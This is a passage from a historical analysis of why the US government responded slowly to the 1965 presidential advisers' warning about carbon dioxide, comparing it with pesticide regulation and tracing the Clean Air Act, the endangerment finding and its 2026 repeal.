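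The API had paid for relevant research before this, after scientists at the California Institute of Technology proposed a study of carbon isotopes in 1954. In 1968 its consultants advised it that carbon dioxide deserved as much concern as smog and soot, according to Inside Climate News' *CO2's Role in Global Warming Has Been on the Oil Industry's Radar*. Supran told the senators that one report the API commissioned had warned that warming was almost certain by 2000. PSAC's subpanel had been that confident only in its prediction that the stratosphere would cool.

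Franta's *Early oil industry disinformation on global warming* dates the oldest known example of the API playing down the danger in public to much later, in a policy booklet of August 1980. This is still nearly a decade earlier than historians had thought. The API admitted in the booklet that fossil fuels might warm the planet, but it attributed this idea to "some scientists" and wrote that carbon dioxide was harmless in itself and that nature was a major source of it. Franta considers this false and misleading. The claim that carbon dioxide is harmless "in itself" was beside the point, because the concern was its effect on the climate.

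The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Decades of Deceit* (2025), an advocacy report that supports lawsuits against oil companies, argues that the companies had detailed and accurate knowledge for decades while they deceived the public. Ikard's speech does not support the word "detailed" for 1965, when PSAC itself could give only a very wide range for the warming. The API's booklet came nearly 15 years after his speech. Unless historians find earlier examples of public disinformation, it cannot explain why the government did so little about carbon dioxide in the 1960s and 1970s.

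### Speth and Loetscher on the government's own role

James Gustave Speth puts more of the blame on the government, arguing that officials knew about the danger and still promoted fossil fuels. He led the White House Council on Environmental Quality under Carter and later wrote *They Knew: The US Federal Government's Fifty-Year Role in Causing the Climate Crisis*. YES! Magazine's *What They Knew* (2022) points out that his subtitle accuses the government of "causing" the crisis, not merely ignoring it. In a letter in Yale University's *Gus Speth '64 writes a new and confrontational book* (2021), Speth describes the government's part from Johnson to Trump as "leading and affirmative".

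Speth told The World (2021) that people do not appreciate how much scientists and officials understood more than 40 years earlier, and cited the memo that Frank Press, Carter's science adviser, sent the president in 1977. Speth witnessed some of these events, but he was also making a case, and his book grew out of work for Our Children's Trust, which backs young people's climate lawsuits.

The best evidence for Speth's argument comes from Carter's program to make liquid fuel from coal and shale, which *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010) describes. In July 1979, Carter proposed spending $88 billion on it. Gordon MacDonald of JASON argued in The Washington Post against subsidizing these fuels because of the extra carbon dioxide. A Department of Energy official had suggested that the program would increase the world's emissions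 in 1990 by only about 1 percent, which she considered insignificant. The ecologist George Woodwell replied that her analysis gave little basis for making the problem worse.

In April 1980 Press wrote to Speth about a draft warning about carbon dioxide by Speth's council. Press thought the draft overemphasized the dangers, and he said it was "a serious disservice to the public to raise widespread concern" about something so uncertain during an energy crisis. The council revised the draft and published it in January 1981. By then Congress had passed the Energy Security Act of June 1980, which created a corporation to promote the production of two million barrels of synthetic fuel a day by 1992.

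EPA did not take up the issue either. In a 1980 article about coal and the environment, the agency's deputy administrator, Barbara Blum, wrote that the administration planned to triple coal use by 1995. She discussed acid rain and water quality but not carbon dioxide.

These events fit Speth's charge quite well. Officials knew about carbon dioxide, and Press criticized a warning while Congress was making a decision about fuel. But this happened 14 years after PSAC's report, and the oil crisis gave Carter's officials another strong motive.

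Audrey Loetscher also treats federal policy as part of the problem, studying the government and the fossil fuel industry together from 1957 to 1992 instead of assuming that companies simply captured reluctant officials. This approach makes sense for synthetic fuels, where Carter himself proposed the subsidy, but it is harder to apply to 1965. The federal government was already helping people burn more coal and oil, but supporting a fuel for ordinary economic reasons is different from suppressing a warning about it.

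### What was there to obstruct?

The main objection to this view, as applied to carbon dioxide, is that there was hardly any policy to obstruct before the late 1980s. Nierenberg and his co-authors quote Spencer Weart's judgment that "nobody of consequence proposed to regulate CO2 emissions" around 1980. Companies and officials may have known about the danger and done nothing, like most people who knew about it.

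Scientists themselves were advising the government to wait, so politicians who took this advice were not ignoring the experts. The JASON physicists wrote in 1979 that it was "not the proper moment to undertake far-reaching actions". In 1980 a National Academy of Sciences group under the economist Thomas Schelling, which included Revelle and Woodwell, told officials that "we can learn faster than the problem can develop".

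Defenders of the resistance view have two good replies. First, people were discussing alternatives to fossil fuels well before the late 1980s. Inside Climate News' *Governments Knew the Risks of Global Warming as They Chose Fossil-Fueled Growth* describes a 1968 symposium in France where government and industry representatives considered them in detail. Second, powerful interests can keep proposals from reaching Congress, and such influence leaves few documents.

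The first reply shows that people had ideas, but not that anyone in Washington had proposed a law. The second is plausible but hard to test, because the absence of proposals would count as evidence of obstruction. Synthetic fuels are a better counterexample. MacDonald helped write the JASON report that advised against far-reaching action, but he also wanted the government not to subsidize a dirtier fuel. Officials could take that advice without limiting anyone's emissions. The objection is therefore strong for 1965 to 1978 and weaker after that.

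### The dispute over *Changing Climate*

Senator Ribicoff, who had led the pesticide hearings in 1963, was also worried about synthetic fuels. Partly to satisfy him, Congress ordered a carbon dioxide study from the Academy in the Energy Security Act. The study, *Changing Climate*, appeared in October 1983. William Nierenberg, a physicist who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, chaired the committee that wrote it. Revelle and Joseph Smagorinsky, who had both served on PSAC's 1965 subpanel, contributed chapters. The committee expressed deep concern and asked for more research, but it did not recommend an immediate move away from fossil fuels.

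Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued in 2008 that Nierenberg had played down the danger. In their account, scientists were beginning to agree by 1980 that the world should limit carbon dioxide. They said Nierenberg thought people would easily adapt, so he wrote the summary and conclusions to favor the committee's two economists over its physical scientists. They also suggested that his conservative politics had influenced him.

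Nicolas Nierenberg, the chairman's son, and his two co-authors replied in 2010 after searching the committee's papers. They argue that the summary reflected the views of the whole committee. The two sides disagree about several points:

- **Why the Academy chose Nierenberg:** Oreskes and her co-authors thought his role in Ronald Reagan's transition team made him a natural choice. But an Academy board asked him to lead the preliminary group in 1979, a year before Reagan's election.
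- **Why economists took part:** Congress had asked for an assessment of economic and social effects, and Schelling had just led the Academy's study of them.
- **Sea level:** Oreskes and her co-authors thought the summary hid Revelle's fear that the West Antarctic ice might soon collapse. In his chapter, Revelle predicted a rise of about 70 centimetres in a century, well below earlier estimates of 144 to 217, and expected any collapse to come later.
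- **Whose views the summary gave:** The first 13 of its 21 numbered paragraphs are about science.

The committee wrote in its summary that doubling carbon dioxide would probably cause warming near the lower end of the usual range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C. Oreskes and her co-authors say that Nierenberg inserted this without evidence. The reply traces it to a panel under Gunter Weller, which compared past warming with the past rise in carbon dioxide. By 1983 the air contained about 340 ppm. This was a rise of 13 percent if the pre-industrial level was 300 ppm, but 28 percent if it was 265 ppm, as another committee member thought possible. If the larger rise had produced the same warming, the climate was less sensitive to carbon dioxide. Weller's panel concluded that with a pre-industrial level of 265 ppm, a doubling should cause less than about 3°C of warming.

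Another reason for the calm tone was the economist William Nordhaus's emissions forecast. He expected carbon dioxide to double around 2070, whereas the growth rate used in many earlier studies implied 2035. Most outside reviewers thought the draft was balanced. The physicist Alvin Weinberg complained that it gave an impression of "let's cool it", but another critic thought the committee should have done more to calm the public.

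On most of these points, Nierenberg and colleagues have the stronger evidence. They cite minutes, letters and chapters that contradict specific claims, and John Perry, the committee's executive secretary, remembered no member objecting to the summary. But they could not find the draft that went to reviewers or the committee's formal reply, so they cannot show exactly how the summary changed. Although the members endorsed its general conclusions, some may have preferred a different emphasis.

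Nierenberg does not fit the resistance view very well, even if Oreskes and her co-authors are right about his motives. He did not represent a fuel company or a department that promoted coal. He had helped Charles David Keeling with his continuing trouble funding carbon dioxide measurements, and his institution stood to gain if the government took more interest in the climate.

Reagan's officials found *Changing Climate* useful. Two days before it appeared, the EPA had published much more alarming forecasts, including warming of about 5°C by 2100. EPA staff estimated that even a ban on coal and shale oil from 2000 would reduce this only to 3.5°C, and they considered such a ban politically and economically impossible. The administration dismissed the EPA's report as overblown and pointed to *Changing Climate* instead. It could have done this whether or not Nierenberg had softened the summary.

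## The view that the warnings did lead to action, slowly

The scientists' modest requests and the resistance of departments and companies are explanations for inaction, but the government arguably did act, only slowly. This is mostly true for pesticides, as the 1964 law and the 1972 cancellation of DDT show.

For carbon dioxide, the best evidence comes from Oreskes and colleagues, who studied what Congress knew when it passed the Clean Air Act of 1970. EPA still gets most of its power over air pollution from that law, and about four decades later the agency began using it to limit greenhouse gases. If the legislators who wrote the Act had carbon dioxide partly in mind, the warnings of the 1960s helped produce a law that could control the gas.

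PSAC's report deserves credit only if Congress had heard about the problem before it passed the Act, meant the Act to cover carbon dioxide, and did so partly because of the report. Oreskes and her co-authors were interested in what Congress knew and intended, not in crediting PSAC, so their evidence is much stronger on the first two points than on the third.

### What Senator Muskie had read

Edmund Muskie, the Act's leading supporter, chaired the Senate subcommittee on air and water pollution. His papers are at Bates College in Maine, and they contain a surprising amount about carbon dioxide:

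- In 1965 two people sent him an article from *Science* by James Dixon and James Lodge, who thought that a long rise in carbon dioxide might change the global climate. One of the senders was Walter Orr Roberts, the director of the National Center for Atmospheric Research. On 1 October Muskie wrote to Lodge that he had read it.
- Senator Jennings Randolph of West Virginia sent him a 1965 magazine article that warned of melting ice caps and flooded cities.
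- His office kept the program of a June 1967 meeting at which Charles David Keeling spoke on carbon dioxide as "a potential world-wide air pollutant".
- In October 1967 the secretary of commerce sent him a report on cars and air pollution, one day before its release. Its section on weather described the greenhouse effect and the possibility of rising seas. Muskie asked for the second part at once.

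Most of this shows only what Muskie's staff kept. His quick reply about the 1967 report, for example, could easily have come from his interest in electric cars. But his letter to Lodge is good evidence that he personally knew about the problem five years before the Act.

Muskie also attended a national conference on air pollution in December 1966, where several speakers discussed carbon dioxide. Morris Neiburger, a meteorologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought it might be necessary "to limit or eliminate the use of fossil fuels". Muskie did not mention the gas in his own speech, but he asked for air quality criteria that would cover "subtle, long-term effects" and that the government could change as new hazards appeared.

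Randolph chaired the full committee that produced the Act. In December 1969 he told an international meeting that scientists needed a worldwide monitoring system, partly to find out where carbon dioxide was increasing and how it affected the climate.

In March 1969 a viewer in Seattle wrote to Senator Henry Jackson about the poet Allen Ginsberg, who had said on *The Merv Griffin Show* that pollution from cars could melt the polar ice caps. The viewer wanted officials to deny the claim. Jackson forwarded the letter to Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, who refused to deny it. DuBridge replied that carbon dioxide was increasing, that its effect on the climate was "by no means clear", and that people were "performing a gigantic experiment on ourselves".

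In July 1970 the White House received a draft of the first annual report of the Council on Environmental Quality, a new group that advised the president. John Whitaker, a Nixon aide, called the draft's chapter on how people were unintentionally changing the weather and climate "particularly hairy". The council's chairman, Russell Train, told Muskie's subcommittee that carbon dioxide and particles in the air could have "dramatic and long-term effects on the world's temperature". Material from the report appears in the Congressional Record for 21 September, a few pages after the speech in which Muskie warned the Senate of irreversible changes to the climate.

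The senators who mattered most to the Act had therefore heard of the problem. It is less certain how much Congress as a whole had heard. Grist reports that Oreskes has found more than 100 congressional hearings before the Act that examined carbon dioxide and the greenhouse effect, but she and her co-authors left most of this evidence for a second article. In the abstract of an earlier draft, they wrote that witnesses had discussed the gas "specifically and explicitly" in hearings on the Act itself. They left this claim out of the published abstract but kept it in the introduction.

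Other scholars had already reached similar conclusions. The law professor Richard Revesz wrote in 2020 that members of Congress had known and worried about carbon dioxide's effect on the climate. In Inside Climate News' *Memo to the Supreme Court*, Michael Burger, who directs a climate law center at Columbia University, says the newer work adds breadth and depth to the existing evidence.

### The words "weather" and "climate"

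The Act requires EPA to set standards for a pollutant from new vehicles if its administrator judges that the pollutant contributes to air pollution that endangers "public health or welfare". The Act counts effects on weather and climate as effects on welfare, so a gas can count as dangerous even if breathing it does no harm. Oreskes and her co-authors trace the word "climate" to a June 1970 draft of the bill, which provided for research on "climatic modification". The environmental council's draft report reached Whitaker a month later, so the word probably did not come from that report.

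The senators probably meant global climate rather than local conditions, such as the fog and haze over a smoky city, though a skeptic could dispute this. Oreskes and her co-authors note that speakers at a 1967 House hearing used "climate" for the whole planet and "microclimate" or "climates" for anything smaller. This is only modest support, since those speakers were discussing a biology program in the other chamber three years earlier. Muskie's own speech is better evidence, because he used the word "irreversible", which would be a strange way to describe haze that clears once the smoke stops.

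But even someone thinking about the global climate might not have been thinking mainly about carbon dioxide. Scientists were still arguing about the cooling effect of dust, and Train had mentioned particles as well as carbon dioxide. Gordon MacDonald, who worked with Train at the council and later helped write the JASON report, thought at the time that particles had so far affected the climate more than carbon dioxide had. Congress certainly meant the Act to control particles, so it had a reason to put "climate" in the definition even apart from carbon dioxide.

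Experts also disagreed about whether carbon dioxide was a pollutant. Harvard Gazette's *Did lawmakers know role of fossil fuels in climate change* (2024) quotes Colleen Lanier-Christensen, one of Oreskes's co-authors, as saying that climate science and air pollution science were "very much intertwined" in the 1960s. John Middleton, who ran the federal air pollution program, listed carbon dioxide among the pollutants from cars at the 1966 conference. But a commission of the American Association for the Advancement of Science wrote in 1965 that carbon dioxide was "not normally considered an air pollutant", and the American Chemical Society said much the same in 1969. The chemists also argued for treating it separately because nobody could control it without replacing combustion with another energy source, such as nuclear power.

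DuBridge's appearance on *Meet the Press* in December 1969 shows how someone could call carbon dioxide a pollutant without wanting to limit it. Asked whether a pollution-free car would ever be possible, he said no, because burning any fuel produces at least carbon dioxide and water, which "may be regarded as pollutants". He was citing carbon dioxide as an example of pollution that engineers could not remove from a fuel-burning engine.

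Congress could still have given EPA power over carbon dioxide without expecting the agency to use it soon. This fits Muskie's 1966 request for rules that could adapt to unforeseen hazards. It also fits the Act, which listed climate as something to protect but did not name carbon dioxide or require anyone to reduce it. There is fairly good evidence that Congress deliberately left EPA room to deal with climate, but much less that it expected limits on carbon dioxide.

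### How much credit PSAC's report deserves

PSAC's report did reach the people who wrote the Act. Muskie's own subcommittee held the 1966 Senate hearing whose record included it. Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, repeated the report's 25 percent figure in a public health journal in 1968. That December, the American ambassador James Russell Wiggins used it at the United Nations General Assembly and asked whether such a rise would permanently warm the earth. *Fortune* printed the figure in February 1970.

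John Tukey, who had chaired the 1965 panel, also served on a task force on air pollution that Nixon appointed in November 1969. In June 1970, its members told the president that air pollution's greatest consequences for "man's continued life on earth" were its effects on climate.

But Muskie would have known about carbon dioxide without PSAC. He told Lodge that he had read the *Science* article five weeks before Johnson released PSAC's report. The article summarized the work of the AAAS commission, which Dixon chaired. In some respects, the commission went further than Roger Revelle's subpanel. It wanted the country to keep reconsidering its use of fossil fuels as the main source of energy, and wrote that people might eventually "be forced to turn to new sources". The Council on Environmental Quality cited this commission in its own 1970 report.

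Train had another source of information in the Conservation Foundation, which he had led before joining the government. The foundation held a meeting on carbon dioxide in 1963, before PSAC's 1965 report.

By 1970, scientists were also replacing PSAC's estimate. A study led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for the coming United Nations environment conference projected that carbon dioxide would rise about 18 percent, from 320 ppm to 379 ppm, by 2000. The actual level that year was 369 ppm. Keeling and Joseph Smagorinsky, two members of Revelle's subpanel, took part in the study, and the group modeled its charts of fuel use and emissions partly on Revelle's appendix.

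Most of these reports relied on Keeling's measurements, and the same few scientists served on different committees, so the reports were not independent of each other. PSAC's report gave these scientists' work the authority of the president's advisers and supplied an easily quoted number. It probably made Congress somewhat more aware of carbon dioxide, but nothing in the evidence from Oreskes and her co-authors suggests that the Act would have been different without it.

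### *Massachusetts v. EPA* and the endangerment finding

EPA did not use the Act against greenhouse gases until a lawsuit forced it to consider the question. Several states and other plaintiffs argued that the law required the agency to decide whether these gases endangered the public and, if so, to regulate them. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court essentially agreed, five to four. Reader Supported News' *The EPA's Disastrous Plan to End the Regulation of Greenhouse Gases* quotes Harvard law professor Richard Lazarus, who calls it the most important environmental case the Court has ever decided.

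EPA issued its endangerment finding in December 2009, ruling that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The finding did not itself limit emissions, but under the Clean Air Act it required EPA to set standards for new vehicles. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Regulatory Reset*, those standards began with model year 2012. Scripps News reports that limits on power plants and on methane from the oil and gas industry also followed from the finding.

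This sequence is the best argument that the early warnings eventually worked. EPA could regulate carbon dioxide without a new climate law because the 1970 Act was already broad enough. The agency would have had a much weaker case if Congress had listed only the pollutants that worried it most in 1970.

However, the Court based its decision on the Act's "capacious" definition of air pollution and the flexibility the Act gave EPA, not on a finding that Congress had known about climate change. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that in 1970 "the study of climate change was in its infancy". In a footnote, he mentioned the Council on Environmental Quality's report but said that the issue had hardly come up in the debate over the Act.

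Oreskes and her co-authors call Stevens's remark about infancy misleading. They suspect that he borrowed the word from the council's report, where it described deliberate attempts to change the weather. They are right that scientists had been studying carbon dioxide and climate for decades by 1970. But their correction makes it harder to credit the warnings with winning EPA this power, because the judges who ruled in its favor thought Congress had known very little.

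### Four decades without a federal limit

The long delay is the main objection to calling any of this action. The first federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles applied 42 years after the Act and 47 years after PSAC's report:

2012 − 1970 = 42 years
2012 − 1965 = 47 years

The Act may even have made the warming slightly worse at first. Oreskes and her co-authors note that early air pollution laws controlled particles but not carbon dioxide, and that scientists later blamed particles for the mid-twentieth-century cooling. Cleaner air saved people from harm, but it also let more sunlight reach the ground.

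Defenders of the slow-action view can reply that PSAC's subpanel never asked for limits, so the lack of limits does not show that officials ignored its advice. That is fair to Johnson's officials, but someone who judges the warning by what it asked for cannot also credit it with regulations it never requested. The subpanel asked for better measurements and models, and most of the improvements that followed owed little to its report.

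Another reply is that a broad law can be useful long after Congress passes it, as Muskie intended. This is more convincing, but governments of both parties left that opportunity unused for decades. EPA could have made an endangerment finding much sooner. If one vote had changed in 2007, the agency would also have lacked this power, and the same warnings from the 1960s would look much less successful.

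By 2007, scientists also had far stronger evidence than PSAC did, including another four decades of measurements. That evidence probably explains the endangerment finding much better than anything an adviser wrote in 1965. At most, the early warnings made it more likely that a usable law already existed.

### Why the history matters in court

What senators knew in 1970 became a practical legal question with *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a case about power plants. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to base its standards for these plants on the "best system of emission reduction". The justices had to decide whether such a system could work like cap and trade, in which companies across an industry share a limited total of emissions, or whether EPA could require only improvements at individual plants.

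The Court ruled against EPA under what it calls the major questions doctrine. Popular Science's *The lost history of what Americans knew about climate change* explains that the doctrine requires a very clear statement from Congress before an agency can make rules of "vast economic and political significance". Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that judges should look for a "practical understanding of legislative intent", which makes the history of a law relevant.

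Oreskes, Lanier-Christensen and colleagues (2022) had entered this argument before the decision with a Boston Globe article, *The Supreme Court case that could limit the EPA's power*, which answered an industry claim that "no one knew" in 1970 what carbon dioxide might do. Oreskes had begun the study about ten years before its publication, at the suggestion of an environmental lawyer at Harvard. This background may explain why the study focuses more on people who called carbon dioxide a pollutant than on the difference between knowing about the gas and intending to limit it, though it does not make Muskie's letters less genuine.

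They complain that neither side of the Court took the history seriously. Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented in EPA's favor, treated climate change as one of the future problems that Congress "knew it couldn't then know", although Muskie had read about it.

The history could hurt EPA as well as help it. At the 1966 conference, Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, promoted nuclear power partly because fossil fuel plants inevitably release carbon dioxide. Several other experts said that controlling the gas would require changing the country's energy sources. If senators understood this, a skeptical judge could ask why they never mentioned such an enormous change in the Act. Better evidence that Congress knew about carbon dioxide defeats the argument that Congress could not have meant to include the gas, but that evidence is not the clear statement that the major questions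 doctrine requires.

Plaintiffs have used the 1965 warning more directly in constitutional cases. In *Juliana v. United States*, a group of young people argued that the government had violated their rights by promoting fossil fuels despite knowing the danger. A federal appeals court agreed in 2020 that the government had long understood the risk, and cited the Johnson administration's 1965 warning. But it dismissed the case, two to one, because the majority thought judges could not order the remedy the plaintiffs wanted.

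### The repeal of 2026

On 12 February, EPA announced in *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) that it was withdrawing the finding and all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Guillén and Chemnick (2026), in *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback*, point out that EPA made legal arguments in the final rule rather than attacking climate science. According to Nashashibi, in *EPA Rescinds Motor Vehicle GHG Endangerment Finding, Repeals Federal Emissions Standards*, EPA says that the Clean Air Act's section on vehicles does not let it regulate greenhouse gases in response to global climate change. It also cites the major questions doctrine.

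EPA's new position makes Congress's intentions in 1970 relevant again. In Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Oral Comments on the Proposed Repeal of the Endangerment Finding*, former EPA staff accuse the agency of quoting selectively from section 302(h), the part of the Act that lists weather and climate. Opponents also make arguments that do not depend on what senators had read. In comments posted by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, they say that the Supreme Court has already settled the meaning of the section on vehicles, and that later laws confirm EPA's power.

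The first lawsuit against the repeal reached the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., on 18 February, and dozens of other challengers joined over the following weeks. Menton (2026), who supports the repeal, describes in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* a court order of 22 April that set deadlines for preliminary motions but not for the main arguments. One of these motions asked the court to suspend the repeal while the case continued. In June, Chemnick (2026) reported in *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* that environmental and health groups were also suing over the procedure EPA had followed.

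On 29 July about 20 states, several large cities and environmental groups asked the court to pause the case for 30 days. EPA had argued that regulating greenhouse gases from vehicles would be "futile". In their motion, which *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026) quotes, the challengers said that EPA had replaced the analysis behind this claim after the public could no longer comment on it. They wanted EPA to redo that part of its work.

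PSAC's 1965 report could help either side on this point. A lawyer for EPA could quote its remark that even national efforts could not control the changes in climate, and argue that American car standards would achieve little. The challengers could answer that Tukey's panel was describing a worldwide problem, not advising the United States to do nothing.

As of mid-August 2026, the court had still not decided the motions or scheduled written arguments on whether the repeal was legal, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that opposes climate regulation.

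Greenhouse gas limits for power plants and other fixed sources remained in place after the repeal, as did separate fuel economy standards for cars, according to Foley & Lardner's *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding*. But OPB's *Trump’s EPA revokes scientific finding that underpinned US fight against climate change* (2026) says the finding supported nearly all climate rules under the Act, so the remaining greenhouse gas limits may be harder to defend without it. If the courts uphold the repeal, federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles will have lasted about 14 years, roughly a third as long as it took to introduce them after the Act passed.

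## Testing the explanations against the two cases

People who blame officials and companies for the slow response to carbon dioxide assume that scientists knew enough in 1965 to justify doing more than research. Those who blame the scientists' modest request often think the evidence could not have supported a bigger one. Both explanations would matter less if carbon dioxide was a much harder problem than pesticides, or if politicians mainly follow voters, few of whom had heard of the carbon dioxide problem.

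### The 25 percent forecast

The President's Science Advisory Committee forecast that carbon dioxide would rise by 25 percent by 2000, but the appendix measured the rise from the nineteenth century and the main text measured it from 1965. According to NOAA (2024), the average at Mauna Loa was 320.0 ppm in 1965 and 369.7 ppm in 2000. The forecast in the main text was therefore too high, and the one in the appendix was too low.

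| Starting point | Forecast for 2000 | Error | Year the average passed the forecast level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nineteenth century, about 280 ppm | 350 ppm | 20 ppm too low | 1988 |
| 1965, 320 ppm | 400 ppm | 30 ppm too high | 2015 |

The actual rise was 32 percent from the first starting point and 15.5 percent from the second. The history website Bunk counts the forecast as a miss because carbon dioxide reached 350 ppm more than a decade early.

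Most of the error in the appendix concerned the years before 1960. Roger Revelle's subpanel calculated that carbon dioxide in 1960 was about 7 percent above its nineteenth-century level, but 317 ppm is 13 percent above 280 ppm. The subpanel had counted only carbon from fuel, and people had also released a great deal by clearing forests and plowing new land. Its forecast for the next forty years was almost exactly right:

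- Forecast: 1.25 ÷ 1.07 = 1.17, a rise of 17 percent
- Measured: 369.7 ÷ 316.9 = 1.17, a rise of 17 percent

Some of this was luck. The 25 percent figure came from a United Nations projection of energy use. Nobody in 1965 could have foreseen the oil crises of the 1970s, which slowed the growth in fuel use. The subpanel's own three cases implied rises of 7 to 21 percent over the same forty years.

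The main text was much less accurate. Page 9 implied that carbon dioxide would rise by 80 ppm between 1965 and 2000, about 60 percent more than the actual rise of 50 ppm.

### The warming estimate

The subpanel thought that 25 percent more carbon dioxide could warm the air near the ground by 0.6°C to 4°C once the planet had fully adjusted. The ocean takes up heat slowly, so much of the warming from any rise in carbon dioxide arrives decades or even centuries later. By around 2000 the world was about 0.7°C warmer than in the late nineteenth century. That is barely inside the subpanel's range, but the comparison is unfair because the 0.7°C leaves out the warming still to come.

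A fairer test uses the warming that scientists now expect in the end. Their central estimate is about 3°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide. The effect depends on the proportional rise, and a 25 percent rise is about a third of a doubling in this sense (log 1.25 ÷ log 2 = 0.32):

3°C × 0.32 ≈ 1°C

The actual rise of 32 percent by 2000 gives about 1.2°C of warming. Both results are within the subpanel's range, but the top of the range was about four times too high, and a result could easily fall within a range that wide. The comparison with measured temperatures is also rough, because other greenhouse gases added to the warming and particles in the air offset some of it.

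Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald resolved the worst of the uncertainty in 1967, 18 months after the report. Fritz Möller, whose figures the subpanel had used, had balanced heat gains and losses only at the ground, while Manabe and Wetherald balanced them for the whole column of air above it. With relative humidity constant, they found that doubled carbon dioxide would cause about 2.3°C of warming, whereas the subpanel's upper figure had implied 12°C. The request for better models was therefore a good one. But nobody had arranged to report the results to the president, and Daniel Patrick Moynihan still used the old upper figure in his 1969 White House memo.

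Carbon dioxide has since risen far beyond the level the subpanel considered for 2000. *Global Carbon Budget 2026* reports that the global average was 425.6 ppm in 2025 and will be about 427.7 ppm in 2026, 54 percent above the 1750 level. UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026) reports that the seasonal peak at Mauna Loa reached 432.0 ppm in May.

Temperatures have also reached new records. *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026), from the United Nations weather agency, WMO, puts January to September 2026 at about 1.47°C above the 1850–1900 average. October was 1.75°C above that average, and Copernicus, the European Union's climate monitor, considers it virtually certain that the whole year will exceed 1.5°C, as 2024 did (Xinhua, *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold*, 2026). The Xinhua reporters 张 and 朱 calculate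 from preliminary Copernicus data that November was about 2.05°C above the preindustrial level, probably the first month above 2°C (*全球单月平均气温或首次较工业化前高出2摄氏度*, 2026). An exceptionally strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific, raised the latest figures, so they overstate the lasting change.

Scaling the subpanel's range up to a 54 percent rise in carbon dioxide gives an eventual warming of 1.2°C to 7.7°C. The world has already passed the lower figure. The subpanel's most confident temperature prediction has also come true. Satellites have measured cooling in the stratosphere, although ozone loss caused part of it.

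### Being right and having good reasons

A forecast can turn out to be right even if the people who made it had little reason to trust it. In 1965 the scientists had very good evidence for some of their claims and almost none for others.

The subpanel had the best evidence that people were causing the rise in carbon dioxide. Rahmstorf (2015) points out that, by the subpanel's numbers, people were releasing about twice as much carbon dioxide as the air was gaining. The oceans, plants and soils must therefore have been absorbing more than they gave off, so they could not have been the source of the increase. This argument needs only fuel statistics and Charles David Keeling's measurements, and it is much stronger than the subpanel's own carbon-14 test.

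The scientists also had good reason to expect some warming, because the basic physics of infrared radiation was already well established. But they could not say how much, and in 1977 Revelle's National Academies panel still described some of the basic processes of climate change as "poorly understood."

Scientists knew least about whether warming would do harm. According to Physics Today, early researchers mostly expected it to be pleasant. Svante Arrhenius looked forward to "more equable and better climates". In 1957 Revelle told a congressional committee that Southern California and Texas might one day turn into deserts, but everyone understood that he was speculating. The experts at the Conservation Foundation's 1963 meeting thought that forests would probably grow better and that fisheries might gain or lose. They felt confident only that melting glaciers would raise the sea and flood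 low-lying land. As late as 1990, the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change could not say whether doubled carbon dioxide would increase or reduce the world's farm output.

This evidence would not have justified forcing Americans to burn much less fuel in 1965, so it is hard to accuse Johnson's officials of ignoring a proven danger. But it was strong enough to justify inexpensive steps beyond research. The subpanel knew that the ocean would need hundreds or thousands of years to absorb most of the carbon dioxide. If warming proved harmful, nobody could quickly undo it, which was a good reason to prepare before the harm was certain.

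### How the two hazards differed

Carbon dioxide was harder to deal with than persistent pesticides in almost every way.

| | Persistent pesticides in 1963 | Carbon dioxide in 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Dead robins, grebes and salmon | None that scientists could identify |
| Delay before harm | Days to a few years for wildlife, unknown for people | Probably decades, and centuries for most of the rise in sea level |
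| Recovery after people stop | Levels in animals and people fall within years | Carbon dioxide stays high for centuries |
| Substitutes | Other insecticides, some of them more dangerous to handle | Nuclear and hydroelectric power, but very little for cars, trucks and aircraft |
| Cost of control | Mostly higher costs for certain farmers, especially cotton growers | Unknown, but fuel was essential to the whole economy |
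| One country acting alone | Could prevent most of the harm from its own spraying | Could only slow the global rise |

The last difference is one of degree, since American DDT also crossed borders. In 1962–63 the United States exported almost twice as much as it used. But a town that stopped spraying its elms helped its own robins. The United States produced about 30 percent of the world's carbon dioxide from fuel in the mid-1960s, so cutting its emissions by a tenth would have reduced the world total by 3 percent. World fuel use was growing by about 5 percent a year, enough to offset that cut in roughly seven months.

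These differences could explain most of the four-decade gap between the EPA's cancellation of DDT in 1972 and the first federal limits on greenhouse gases. The pesticide panel made more precise requests, but it also had an easier problem.

However, the difficulty of the hazard does not explain everything. DDT was just as persistent on cotton as on cabbage, so its persistence cannot explain why the Department of Agriculture acted on cabbage first. Opposition from cotton growers might explain it, though they may also have had worse substitutes for DDT than cabbage growers had.

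By contrast, a few more stations for measuring carbon dioxide would have cost little, needed no foreign agreement and hurt no industry, but the government took eight years to open any in new places. Neither the difficulty of replacing fossil fuels nor resistance from oil companies can explain that delay. It fits much better with the view that nobody in the government had to answer for the scientists' request by a particular date.

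### What public pressure changed

Rachel Carson had an audience before the pesticide panel met. Without her articles the study might not have happened, and by the time the panel reported, a senator was ready to turn its recommendations into a bill. In its report, the committee acknowledged that concern had spread beyond "citizens of affected areas or members of special-interest groups". Readers also had pesticides in their own homes. Americans used about 45 million pounds a year in cities and around houses, and householders applied much of it themselves.

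Carbon dioxide had no well-known book, television documentary or campaign. Johnson acted on Tukey's advice about dirty rivers, which voters could see and smell, but not on the advice about carbon dioxide in the same volume. But he also had an existing program for rivers, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of public pressure from that of the other advantages.

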